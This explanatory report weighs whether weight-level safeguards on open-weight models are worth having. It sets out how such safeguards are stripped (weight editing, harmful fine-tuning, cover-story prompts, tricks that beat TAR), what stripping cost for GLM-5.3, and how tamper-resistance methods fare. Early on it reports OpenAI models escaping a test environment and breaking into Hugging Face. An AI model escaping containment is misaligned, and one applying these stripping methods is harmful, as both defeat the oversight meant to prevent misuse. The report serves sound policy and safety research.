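# Are safeguards built into open-weight AI models worth having if anyone can remove them or train a new model?

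## What are weight-level safeguards, and why might they be pointless?

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run on their own computers and change. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released some. Criminals can build on these models, just as small firms and universities can, so developers look for ways to keep them from helping with things like biological weapons or computer break-ins. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can watch how customers use it and cut them off, but it can't do this once people have downloaded the model. Any lasting protection therefore has to be built into the model itself, and this is called a weight-level safeguard. Critics think such safeguards are futile because anyone who has the model can train them away, or can get the same help from a model that never had them.

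The question became political in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. According to Perrigo's *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026), observers widely put open models three to six months behind the closed ones that carried out the attack, and safety advocates feared worse hacks once the open models caught up. That same month, the chipmaker Nvidia and two dozen other companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), against prohibiting open weights.

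### Weights, training and release

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that represent those strengths. Whenever the network makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, and after enough adjustments they encode the model's knowledge and abilities.

Most training happens in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage. Developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a much smaller set of data. A developer might fine-tune a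 general model on radiological images to make it better at reading scans. The procedure works the same way whatever the examples contain, so someone who supplies harmful examples can push the model towards harm while still benefiting from all the pretraining the developer paid for.

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, such as the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi are open-weight but not open source in this sense. The distinction matters less for misuse than it might seem, because the weights alone are enough to run and fine-tune a model.

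Once a developer has published the weights, nobody can take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone else has stored or uploaded again.

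The developer of an open model also can't monitor its use or make users install a fix, because the model runs on machines the developer has no access to. The provider of a closed model can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse in their requests and close accounts. If the developer of an open model finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, users can keep running the old one, and a misuser who benefits from the flaw has every reason to do so.

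Both political camps accept all of this. The signatories of Nvidia's letter concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a prominent sceptic of releasing the most capable models, bases much of his case on the same fact. Nvidia replies there that the risks of misuse "are not unique to open systems".

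### Filters around a model and safeguards inside it

A commercial chatbot includes other software besides a model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. That software can include a filter, a separate program that reads each request or answer and blocks the harmful ones. Filters contribute a good deal to the safety of closed models. Developers can ship a filter with an open model too, and Casper and colleagues think this is valuable, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter out. The essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, which deals with biological risk, concludes that a safeguard on an open model has to be in the weights, because a bad actor can separate the weights from any software around them.

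Developers have three main ways of building a safeguard into a model's weights. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves the knowledge needed to answer them in the weights. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge the model has already acquired. Researchers often pair it with tamper-resistant training, which tries to make a safeguard hard to undo, in some versions by simulating attacks on the model during training. With data filtering, the developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

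The short position paper *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks* describes two ways to keep a model from passing on harmful knowledge. The model can lack the knowledge, or it can always refuse to share it. Unlearning and data filtering aim for the first, and refusal training aims for the second. Tamper resistance matters for both, because an adversary may try to teach the model the missing knowledge or train it to stop refusing.

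### The argument for futility

People usually make the case against weight-level safeguards in a sentence or two. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Enough further training undoes any safeguard in the weights.
2. Anyone who cannot undo the safeguard can train an equivalent model without one, or use an existing model that has none.
3. So safeguards do not change what a determined adversary can do.
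4. A measure that does not change this is not worth its cost.

If all four hold, developers should stop spending effort on weight-level safeguards, and governments have no reason to ask for them.

People with quite different politics claim that training undoes any safeguard. Scott Alexander, who calls himself neutral on open release, points out in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that even if a model's creator trains it not to hack, anybody can download the weights and retrain it to hack. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), writing that open models at the frontier of capability are unsafe and "nothing can fix this". Mowshowitz expects open models to reach dangerous hacking ability within a year and sees three possible responses: repair enough of the world's vulnerable software in time, accept the damage, or make the open models themselves safe. Mowshowitz dismisses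 the last as impossible.

Mowshowitz sees the futility of these safeguards as a reason not to release the most capable models at all. Alexander reports that defenders of open release start from a similar premise: bad people will get hold of open models regardless, so good people should have them too, for defence. Accepting the futility argument therefore doesn't settle whether a developer should release the model.

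The first two premises are about what is possible, not how much money or effort it takes. The third, that safeguards change nothing for a determined adversary, follows only if at least one way around them is cheap and easy enough for that adversary to use.

The fourth premise concerns what developers give up to build safeguards. Part of this is usefulness. According to Casper and colleagues, training methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency, and one otherwise cheap approach to data filtering removed many harmless documents along with the hazardous ones. Money and talent spent on safeguards are also unavailable for defences outside the model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that resilience should be the overarching approach to catastrophic risks, and a reader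 who agrees might well spend the next dollar there. The premise also assumes that only determined adversaries matter. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a safeguard, though they worry about the highly motivated ones.

### Remove, train afresh or switch

The argument runs together three routes around a safeguard, and different things would have to be true for each of them to be open.

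On the removal route, the adversary starts with the guarded model and alters it, usually by fine-tuning it on harmful examples. Another method, which practitioners call abliteration, edits the weights directly to disable the mechanism that produces refusals. Both methods keep the benefit of the original pretraining and require only some computing power, the skill to run the job, and perhaps some harmful data. *Tamper resistance is a moving target* compares the defender's task to designing a clock that can't be made to show a certain time, even by someone who has both the clock and a toolkit. The essay adds that the need for skill is a weak barrier, because AI agents are getting better at this sort of engineering and can do more and more of it for the adversary. The difficulty of removal depends on how well the developer built the safeguard, so this is the route that safeguard research can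 obstruct directly.

An adversary can bypass the safeguard altogether by training an equally capable model from scratch without it. Better safeguards don't make this any harder. The difficulty depends on the price of computing power, the efficiency of training methods and access to data, and over time computing power has become cheaper and training methods more efficient. According to the same essay, the cost of training a new model also limits what tamper resistance can achieve, since nobody will spend more than that on removing a safeguard. This limit varies greatly between models. Evo2, a model trained on the genomes of more than 128,000 species, cost an estimated $10 million to train, a small fraction of the cost of a leading language model. The limit may be lower still, because pretraining covers much material unrelated to the intended misuse, and an adversary who fine-tunes may need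 only the relevant part.

Switching means using another model that is already available. It may take no more than a download, but it depends on what other developers have released. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and concluded that it was no more dangerous than models already available. Within weeks, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Switching stops being an option only if every developer of a sufficiently capable open model adopts safeguards, or if the unguarded models are noticeably worse at the harmful task than the guarded one.

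Once a skilled person removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result, other people can switch to that copy without any skill of their own. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted roughly 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards and that anyone could find by searching for "uncensored" or "abliterated". So a safeguard has to withstand the most capable person willing to publish a copy without it, not just the average misuser.

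### What each side maintains

The position paper on robust safety mechanisms, a brief piece written in a single day, replies directly to the futility argument. That argument holds that because people can tamper with safeguards, through fine-tuning or targeted changes to the weights, work on making them robust is futile. The paper calls this reasoning flawed. It agrees that tampering is possible but argues that research can change how many resources it takes. As evidence, it cites two training methods. TAR keeps a model refusing harmful requests after an adversary has fine-tuned it, and ReFAT spreads the refusal mechanism across many of the model's parameters so that it is harder to remove. The paper calls for further work to measure how gains in tamper resistance affect the resources an attacker needs. It does not address the other two routes, training a new model and switching models.

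A sceptical reader replied underneath it with a good, short statement of the opposing view. The reader tries to picture a world in which widely deployed open-weight agents keep following their developers' rules even though their owners are free to alter the weights and the surrounding software. Developers have removed the dangerous data from the training set, but it is still on the public internet, where these agents do their research. The agents earn money, hire other agents and build new ones, either from scratch or from pieces of other open models. In a science-fiction novel, the reader remarks, the next chapter would be about how this fragile system fails. The comment touches on all three routes and adds that a model can get around data filtering without any change to its weights by looking up the missing knowledge.

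Several of Casper and colleagues build and test these defences, yet they accept the sceptics' premise that, with enough fine-tuning on enough data, an adversary can undo the safeguards of any model. Developers, they write, can "only hope to make harmful forms of fine-tuning sufficiently onerous". They still list tamper-resistant training and data filtering among the field's main open problems, because they judge a safeguard by how much work it makes for an adversary. Even if a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to run that many. They think it is not yet clear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to form a meaningful barrier.

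## What does it cost today to remove an open model's safeguards?

Removing the refusal training from one of the most capable open models costs between $1,200 and $4,400 in rented computing power. Those figures come from work on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI in China) launched in August 2026. Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws in software. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. About a month after the weights came out, the American developer Anthropic published an account of removing those safeguards.

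### What GLM-5.3 can do

Five months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do what an attacker wants. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected defenders, but expected other developers to match it eventually. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that such models have now arrived, including GLM-5.3.

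*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures. Vonk usually argues for running models on one's own machine, so a bias against open weights is unlikely. In one test, the models had to build a complete exploit for a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second test, on 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3 and only two months older, scored zero.

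The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its own assessment on 17 September, calling GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but putting it about four months behind the best American models. In CAISI's tests on the Chrome benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% and the best American model scored 100%. Anthropic's results showed a much narrower gap, but Vonk explains that the two organisations scored the models differently. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, whereas Anthropic included every attempt and gave credit only for complete exploits. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by Irregular, a security research firm, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best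 result the firm has recorded for an openly available model.

### What removal cost and what it did

As released, GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. Anthropic tried three ways around this in a simulated environment, with fifty runs of each variant. Telling the model a false cover story worked 64% of the time. A method that requires control of the software running the model worked 92% of the time. After Anthropic edited the weights, the model complied in every run.

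According to Vonk, the editing took about 2,200 hours of computing on GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models, and cost roughly $4,400. In a footnote, Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need closer to 600 hours, or $1,200. Both figures work out at $2 an hour, so they cover chip rental but not wages. Most of the difference is computing time spent learning how to do the editing, which a team needs only the first time. The edited model refused between 2% and 12% of a separate set of clearly harmful requests.

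Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk points out that a report warning about open weights serves Anthropic's commercial interests, although the concern may still be genuine. Evidence from outside Anthropic also supports the finding that removal works. Other people put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release, and the maker of one claims a refusal rate of 7.5%, which is within Anthropic's range. The evidence for the dollar figure is weaker because it comes from one company's experience with one model.

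In Anthropic's comparison with its own products, Fasano and colleagues report that the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models, and they describe GLM-5.3 as having no "meaningful safeguards". But Anthropic could try only one of the three methods, the cover story, on Claude in the form that customers use. The other two are impossible there because the company controls the weights and the software around them. So the comparison is good evidence that keeping weights private prevents tampering, but very weak evidence about whether Claude's refusal training would last longer than Z.ai's if somebody published Claude's weights.

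### Some misuse needs no removal

A safeguard can also have gaps that make removal unnecessary. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) gives an example. CAISI gave the model 30 requests with openly malicious purposes, such as sabotage or evading security software, and it refused most of them. It also held up fairly well against 30 publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model past its refusals. Even the most effective jailbreaks tended to make the answers less detailed.

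CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required it to develop exploits over as many as 300 steps, without stating any malicious intent. The model never refused, so somebody who wanted exploits would have paid nothing to get past the safeguards. The price of stripping a model is therefore an upper limit on what a misuser has to pay, and for some purposes a misuser pays much less. The cover story that so often worked on GLM-5.3 seems to exploit the same weakness, since in both cases the model's behaviour depended on how the request was framed. Z.ai may not regard GLM-5.2's compliance as a failure, because security professionals also write exploits to find out which flaws are serious, and a model that refused all such work would be of little use to them.

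GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. The comparison with the American models is also uneven here, because CAISI ran them with their developers' filters on, while anyone can run GLM-5.2 without filters.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only by prompting it, without changing its weights. It therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, and warns that users who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust these are. CAISI, a government agency, and Anthropic, a company with a commercial interest, agree on this point. The July report supports the claim by citing known removal methods, while Anthropic tested it on GLM-5.3.

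### Does removal make a model worse?

Cheap removal would matter much less if it also made the model much less capable, but GLM-5.3 showed no drop on science questions after Anthropic edited it to remove its safeguards. Science questions are an imperfect measure of skill at hacking or laboratory work, but a large loss of general ability would probably have lowered the model's score.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence from smaller models. It was the research behind press reports in August 2026 that anyone can make any open model harmful without making it less capable. The researchers attacked 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families in nine ways. For each pairing of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings to see what a persistent attacker could achieve. They scored the model's responses to harmful requests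 from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

At least one attack succeeded on each of the 21 models. The worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74 for all of them, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores in some cases, so a business adapting a model for its own purposes can weaken the safeguards without intending to.

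When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on lost ability and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. A model this damaged will go along with a dangerous request but may have nothing useful to offer. A careless attacker can therefore ruin a model and not notice from the harmfulness score alone. An attacker who tries several settings and checks the results can avoid most of the damage with some extra computing.

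The press version somewhat overstates these findings. Hossain and colleagues allowed a small loss, up to a tenth of a model's score on the knowledge test, and used that test as a proxy for the model's other abilities. They show that when a model lost a tenth or more of its score on it, its scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions usually fell by a similar amount. The test is therefore a decent way to detect serious damage, but it is weaker evidence that a model which passes has kept every specialised skill an attacker might want.

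"Any open model" is also too strong, because most of the 21 models had fewer than 8 billion parameters and the study covered only safeguards that work by refusal. In preliminary experiments on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples brought the scores to 0.86 and 0.93. Both scores were higher than those from the same method on the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. Size did not protect these two models, and the GLM-5.3 result suggests that it does not protect the largest models either.

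### One person pays and everyone else downloads

Once someone has paid to remove a model's safeguards, they can share the stripped copy, so nobody else has to pay for removal again. If a copy cost $1,200 to make and a thousand people use it, removal cost $1.20 per user. In practice, most users pay nothing because the person who made the copy gives it away.

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). Casper counted roughly 7,000 in 2025. These counts don't measure how many people use the models or how capable they are, and they can include many altered versions of one popular original. By November 2026, though, the site was hosting altered versions of some recent and powerful models, including GLM-5.3, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Moonshot's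 Kimi K3.1.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is unclear whether this covers a model that will answer anything, and the site's enforcement hasn't clarified it. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Another version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed, from the same uploader, stayed up, though users must accept conditions to access the files. Models that other uploaders openly advertise for offensive hacking also stayed up, including one whose creators claim to have tested it by producing working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

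Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, calls the collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but thinks giving everyone a stripped model is different. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that stripped models were "certainly problematic".

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed one of the tools for removing safeguards, regards safety training as censorship and says that removing it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He attributes most of the demand to legitimate research, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of the investigation. Woodward acknowledges that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology,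 doubts that such benefits outweigh the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release.

Weidmann has an interest in describing the demand as legitimate, and there seem to be no good figures on it. If the description is right, a criminal can benefit from work that researchers and hobbyists did for their own reasons, even if the criminal would never have spent $1,200 or learned the technique. So to keep modified models from criminals, removal has to be expensive or difficult enough to deter harmless enthusiasts too, if they are willing to share what they make.

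A user who downloads a stripped copy still has to run it. GLM-5.3 is too large for a laptop, so users without data-centre hardware have to rent some. famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes a company that stripped GLM-5.3 itself, keeps the altered weights on its own machines and charges customers to use the model over the internet, so they need neither expertise nor hardware. Unlike someone who uploads the weights, such a company can still monitor its customers and cut them off.

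None of this shows how much harm has resulted. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

### Why refusal is cheap to remove

The first premise of the futility argument is that enough further training undoes any safeguard in the weights. This is true of the refusal training on today's open models, and a modest amount of further training is enough. That is partly because refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only needs to stop the model from declining. In 2024 Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request. Disabling such a small part leaves the rest of the model largely intact, which fits the finding that GLM-5.3 answered science questions as well after the change as before it.

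Arditi now feels "a bit torn" about the practice that grew out of this research. According to 何, Arditi would like a middle option between models that their developers fully control and models with almost every restriction removed, so that people could customise a model without losing all its safeguards.

This explanation applies to a safeguard that hides knowledge the model still has behind a mechanism that is easy to isolate. An attacker would have to do more work if the developer had spread the mechanism through the network, trained the model to withstand tampering, or kept the knowledge out of the model. Hossain and colleagues' 21 models included some with purpose-built defences, but none that relied on leaving the knowledge out. The low cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards is therefore a poor guide to the cost of overcoming a safeguard of a different design.

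## Can a model be trained to resist the removal of its safeguards?

Developers can make a safeguard harder to remove by practising its removal during training. They fine-tune a copy of the model the way a misuser would, measure how well the attack worked, and adjust the original so that the same attack works less well. They repeat this many times, hoping the model will also resist attacks they never practised, and it does resist some. But other researchers have got past nearly all of these defences with ordinary fine-tuning, and the defences that held up best made the model noticeably less capable.

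Researchers usually measure resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps it takes to remove the safeguards. In each step, the attacker runs a batch of examples through the model and changes the weights slightly so that its answers become more like the examples. Fine-tuning undoes ordinary safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps, according to Casper and colleagues.

### Self-destructing models

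Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set out to make harmful adaptation so expensive that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". They assumed that the weights of powerful models would become public sooner or later, by release or by leak, and wanted a last layer of defence inside the model. They measured success by how much an adversary gains from having it:

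$$\mathcal{E}^{\,n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M\big(f(\theta^{r}, D_n)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the released weights and $\theta^{r}$ for the random weights from which training from scratch begins. $D_n$ is a set of $n$ examples of the harmful task, $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of fine-tuning procedures $f$ that the adversary has the resources to try, and $M$ scores the resulting model on the harmful task. The formula is the adversary's best score starting from the released model minus the best score starting from random weights. If the result is zero or less, the developer's pretraining did not help the adversary. Henderson and colleagues also defined a version that compares how much computing power an adversary needs to reach a given score from each starting point, but they left it for later work.

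The training method has two loops. In the inner loop, a simulated adversary fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps. In the outer loop, the training algorithm changes the original weights so that the fine-tuned copy does worse at that task. It also trains the model on a task it should keep doing well.

Henderson and colleagues tried this on a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies. The model was supposed to recognise people's professions but not their gender. Recognising gender stood in for the demographic sorting an oppressive government might want. They let the adversary try 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings and repeated the whole search six times. With every amount of data they tested, the protected model was about as bad at identifying gender as a model with random weights. An earlier method with no inner loop did not hinder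 the adversary. Simulated attacks of 16 steps were enough to stop adversaries who trained for up to 1,000 steps.

That last result made the approach attractive because it suggested that a developer could train a model against short attacks and protect it from much longer ones. But the experiment covered one tiny model and one blocked task, which the developer knew in advance and had data for. Henderson and colleagues warned that people might trust the method too much, and they expected adversaries to learn to get past some versions of it.

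### How TAR works

Two years later, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues adapted the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They called their method TAR, for "tampering attack resistance". They mainly aimed to stop a model from using hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry or computer security, and trained a separate model for each field. The conference version (2025) keeps the method but corrects some of the results.

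TAR begins with a safeguard that doesn't have to resist tampering. When a model processes a passage, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. To create the safeguard, TAR trains the model to turn those numbers into random noise if the passage is hazardous, while still predicting harmless text normally. This hides the hazardous knowledge well, but fine-tuning brings most of it back.

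The second stage is meant to prevent that. Each round goes as follows:

1. A simulated attacker copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, mostly on hazardous text.
2. The training program tests the attacked copy on hazardous text that the attacker did not use.
3. It calculates which change to the weights would make the attacked copy worse at predicting that text, and makes this change to the original model.
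4. In the same update, it pulls the original model back towards its normal behaviour on harmless text.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 of these rounds. For the biology model, they used six simulated attackers, which trained on three kinds of data at two learning rates (which set how far the weights move in each step). Calculating exactly how every original weight affects the outcome of a 64-step attack would take far too much computing, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. The program takes the change that would have spoiled the attacked copy and applies it directly to the original.

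In symbols, the developer looks for the weights $\theta$ that give the lowest value of this sum:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{a \in A}\big[\,T(a(\theta), H)\,\big] + \beta\, R(\theta, B)$$

- $A$ is the set of simulated attacks, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over attacks $a$ drawn from it.
- $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after one of those attacks.
- $H$ is the hazardous text kept back for testing the attacked copy.
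- $T$, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked copy is still bad at predicting that text.
- $B$ is a collection of harmless text, and $R$ is low when the model still handles it normally.
- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers the developer picks to set how much each half of the sum counts.

The term that preserves ordinary ability has two parts of its own:

$$R(\theta, B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in B}\Big[\,P(\theta, x) + \big\lVert v(\theta, x) - v(\theta_0, x) \big\rVert^2\,\Big]$$

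For each harmless passage $x$, $P(\theta, x)$ is the model's ordinary error in predicting the next token. The model represents the passage as a list of numbers, $v(\theta, x)$, and $v(\theta_0, x)$ is the list it produced with $\theta_0$, its weights just after the initial safeguard and before any practice attacks. The second part is the squared distance between the two lists, which penalizes changes in how the model represents harmless text.

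TAR differs mainly in $T$ from the method of Henderson and colleagues, who tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this with a chat model, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of each attack, then fell as the attacker recovered. So they trained for high entropy, a measure of uncertainty, instead. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and entropy is highest when all the tokens are equally likely. An attacker can't get good predictions from a model whose entropy stays this high, and by the end of TAR's training the simulated attackers failed at all 64 steps.

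### What TAR achieved and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge close to hazardous topics, on which guessing scores 25%. They measured general knowledge with a broad set of exam questions from other subjects. The 2025 version gives these results for the biology model, with the last column averaged over 26 different attacks:

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | General knowledge | Hazardous biology, before attack | Hazardous biology, after attack |
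|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU, an earlier unlearning method | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR's initial safeguard alone | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Full TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The practice attacks clearly helped, since attackers recovered most of the hazardous knowledge when the model was trained without them and little on average when it was trained with them. They also reduced the model's general knowledge by 10.6 percentage points across the three fields. A developer can reduce this loss by accepting weaker protection. When Tamirisa and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ from 4 to 1, general knowledge rose to 62.5% and hazardous knowledge after attack rose to 39.9%. Many developers would probably prefer that trade-off.

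Results varied widely around the average. Of the 26 attacks, 18 left the biology model at 30% or below, but four brought it to 60% or more. Two of those four used a popular and inexpensive form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. An attacker who can try several methods will end up with one that works, so the four most effective attacks matter more than the 18 that the model resisted.

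TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The TAR model was also worse at conversation, and even before any tampering, jailbreaks succeeded against it about twice as often as against the original. The position paper on robust safety mechanisms, written in reply to the futility argument, cites TAR as a way to preserve refusals, the weaker of its two uses.

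The protected biology model could still learn a harmless subject. Fine-tuning it on economics raised its score on economics questions by 5 points and barely changed its hazardous knowledge. But fine-tuning can ruin the model if a user's data happens to include material like the hazardous text, which would be a greater concern for a biology laboratory than for an economist.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

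In the abstract of the 2024 version, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that adversaries cannot remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". They reported tests against 28 adversaries and attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The 2025 abstract replaces "thousands" with "hundreds", and that version reports 26 adversaries and a standard attack of 500 steps. The 2025 abstract also no longer calls tamper resistance "a tractable problem", saying only that progress on it is possible.

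The change followed *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Henderson, who had helped start this line of research. The paper re-examined two defences, TAR and RepNoise, because their creators had made clear claims about which attacks each could withstand. RepNoise trains a model to represent harmful questions and answers as random noise. Its creators reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

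First, Qi and colleagues found that an attacker could have beaten either RepNoise or TAR just by trying again. They ran each attack five times with the original software, changing only the order of the training examples, which fine-tuning programs normally shuffle for each run. For RepNoise, at two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. For TAR, they repeated three attacks that had failed or only partly worked in the original tests. In the best run of each, the model's score on hazardous biology rose from about 25% to above 60%, close to its level before TAR.

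Tamirisa and colleagues then found the reason in their own tests. A fault in a widely used software library had overridden their shuffling settings, so the test attacks used the data in orders that had already appeared in the model's training. With the fault corrected, the model consistently resisted attacks for 500 steps, but its resistance at 1,000 steps depended on how the data was shuffled.

Two other small changes also made the attacks more reliable. One was replacing the original fine-tuning program with a standard one. The other was keeping the first few training steps small. Qi and colleagues found that these steps otherwise produced enormous changes in TAR's weights, which seemed to wreck the model before it could learn anything. They suspect that much of TAR's protection came from this instability. If so, TAR shares some of the weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues had found in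 the earlier method, which hindered attacks mainly at the start.

Even without fine-tuning, the first public version of TAR scored above 45% on hazardous biology, instead of 25%, when Qi and colleagues put the test questions in the model's usual chat format. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to hazardous material in the text they had used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, and retrained the model without it. The new version no longer had this flaw, but it responded badly to harmless biology questions.

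Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on data unrelated to the blocked subject. A model that has lost its knowledge of biological weapons shouldn't recover it from unrelated text. TAR's model largely recovered it, and RepNoise's model largely went back to answering harmful questions after training on 100 harmless examples. Both defences had apparently hidden the knowledge but left it in the weights. This is a good reason to distrust the word "unlearning", and part of the case for leaving hazardous material out of the training data from the start.

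Qi and colleagues also objected to how the first TAR paper presented its results. Of the 28 adversaries in the biology test, 20 were versions of the same attack on the same data with different settings. Only two used the inexpensive kind of fine-tuning that both teams knew could beat TAR, so the average gave the best attack very little weight. Qi's team would prefer something like the ratings for burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open.

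This study's attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, so the results don't directly contradict the later, narrower claim about 500 steps. But Tamirisa and colleagues' own table of 500-step attacks shows the exceptions, and they write that determined adversaries can eventually get around tamper resistance.

### How much is several hundred steps?

In their survey of the field, Casper and colleagues write that creators of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In tests by outsiders, the best result that Casper and colleagues know of is "only around several hundred steps", even for methods designed specifically to withstand tampering.

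The gap is real, but the two figures are in different units. Each step uses a whole batch of examples. Most of the attacks on TAR used batches of 64, so a defence that survived 500 steps of such an attack also survived training on 32,000 examples. With batches of eight, 500 steps would cover only 4,000. A step count therefore means little without the batch size, and it doesn't measure what the attack cost.

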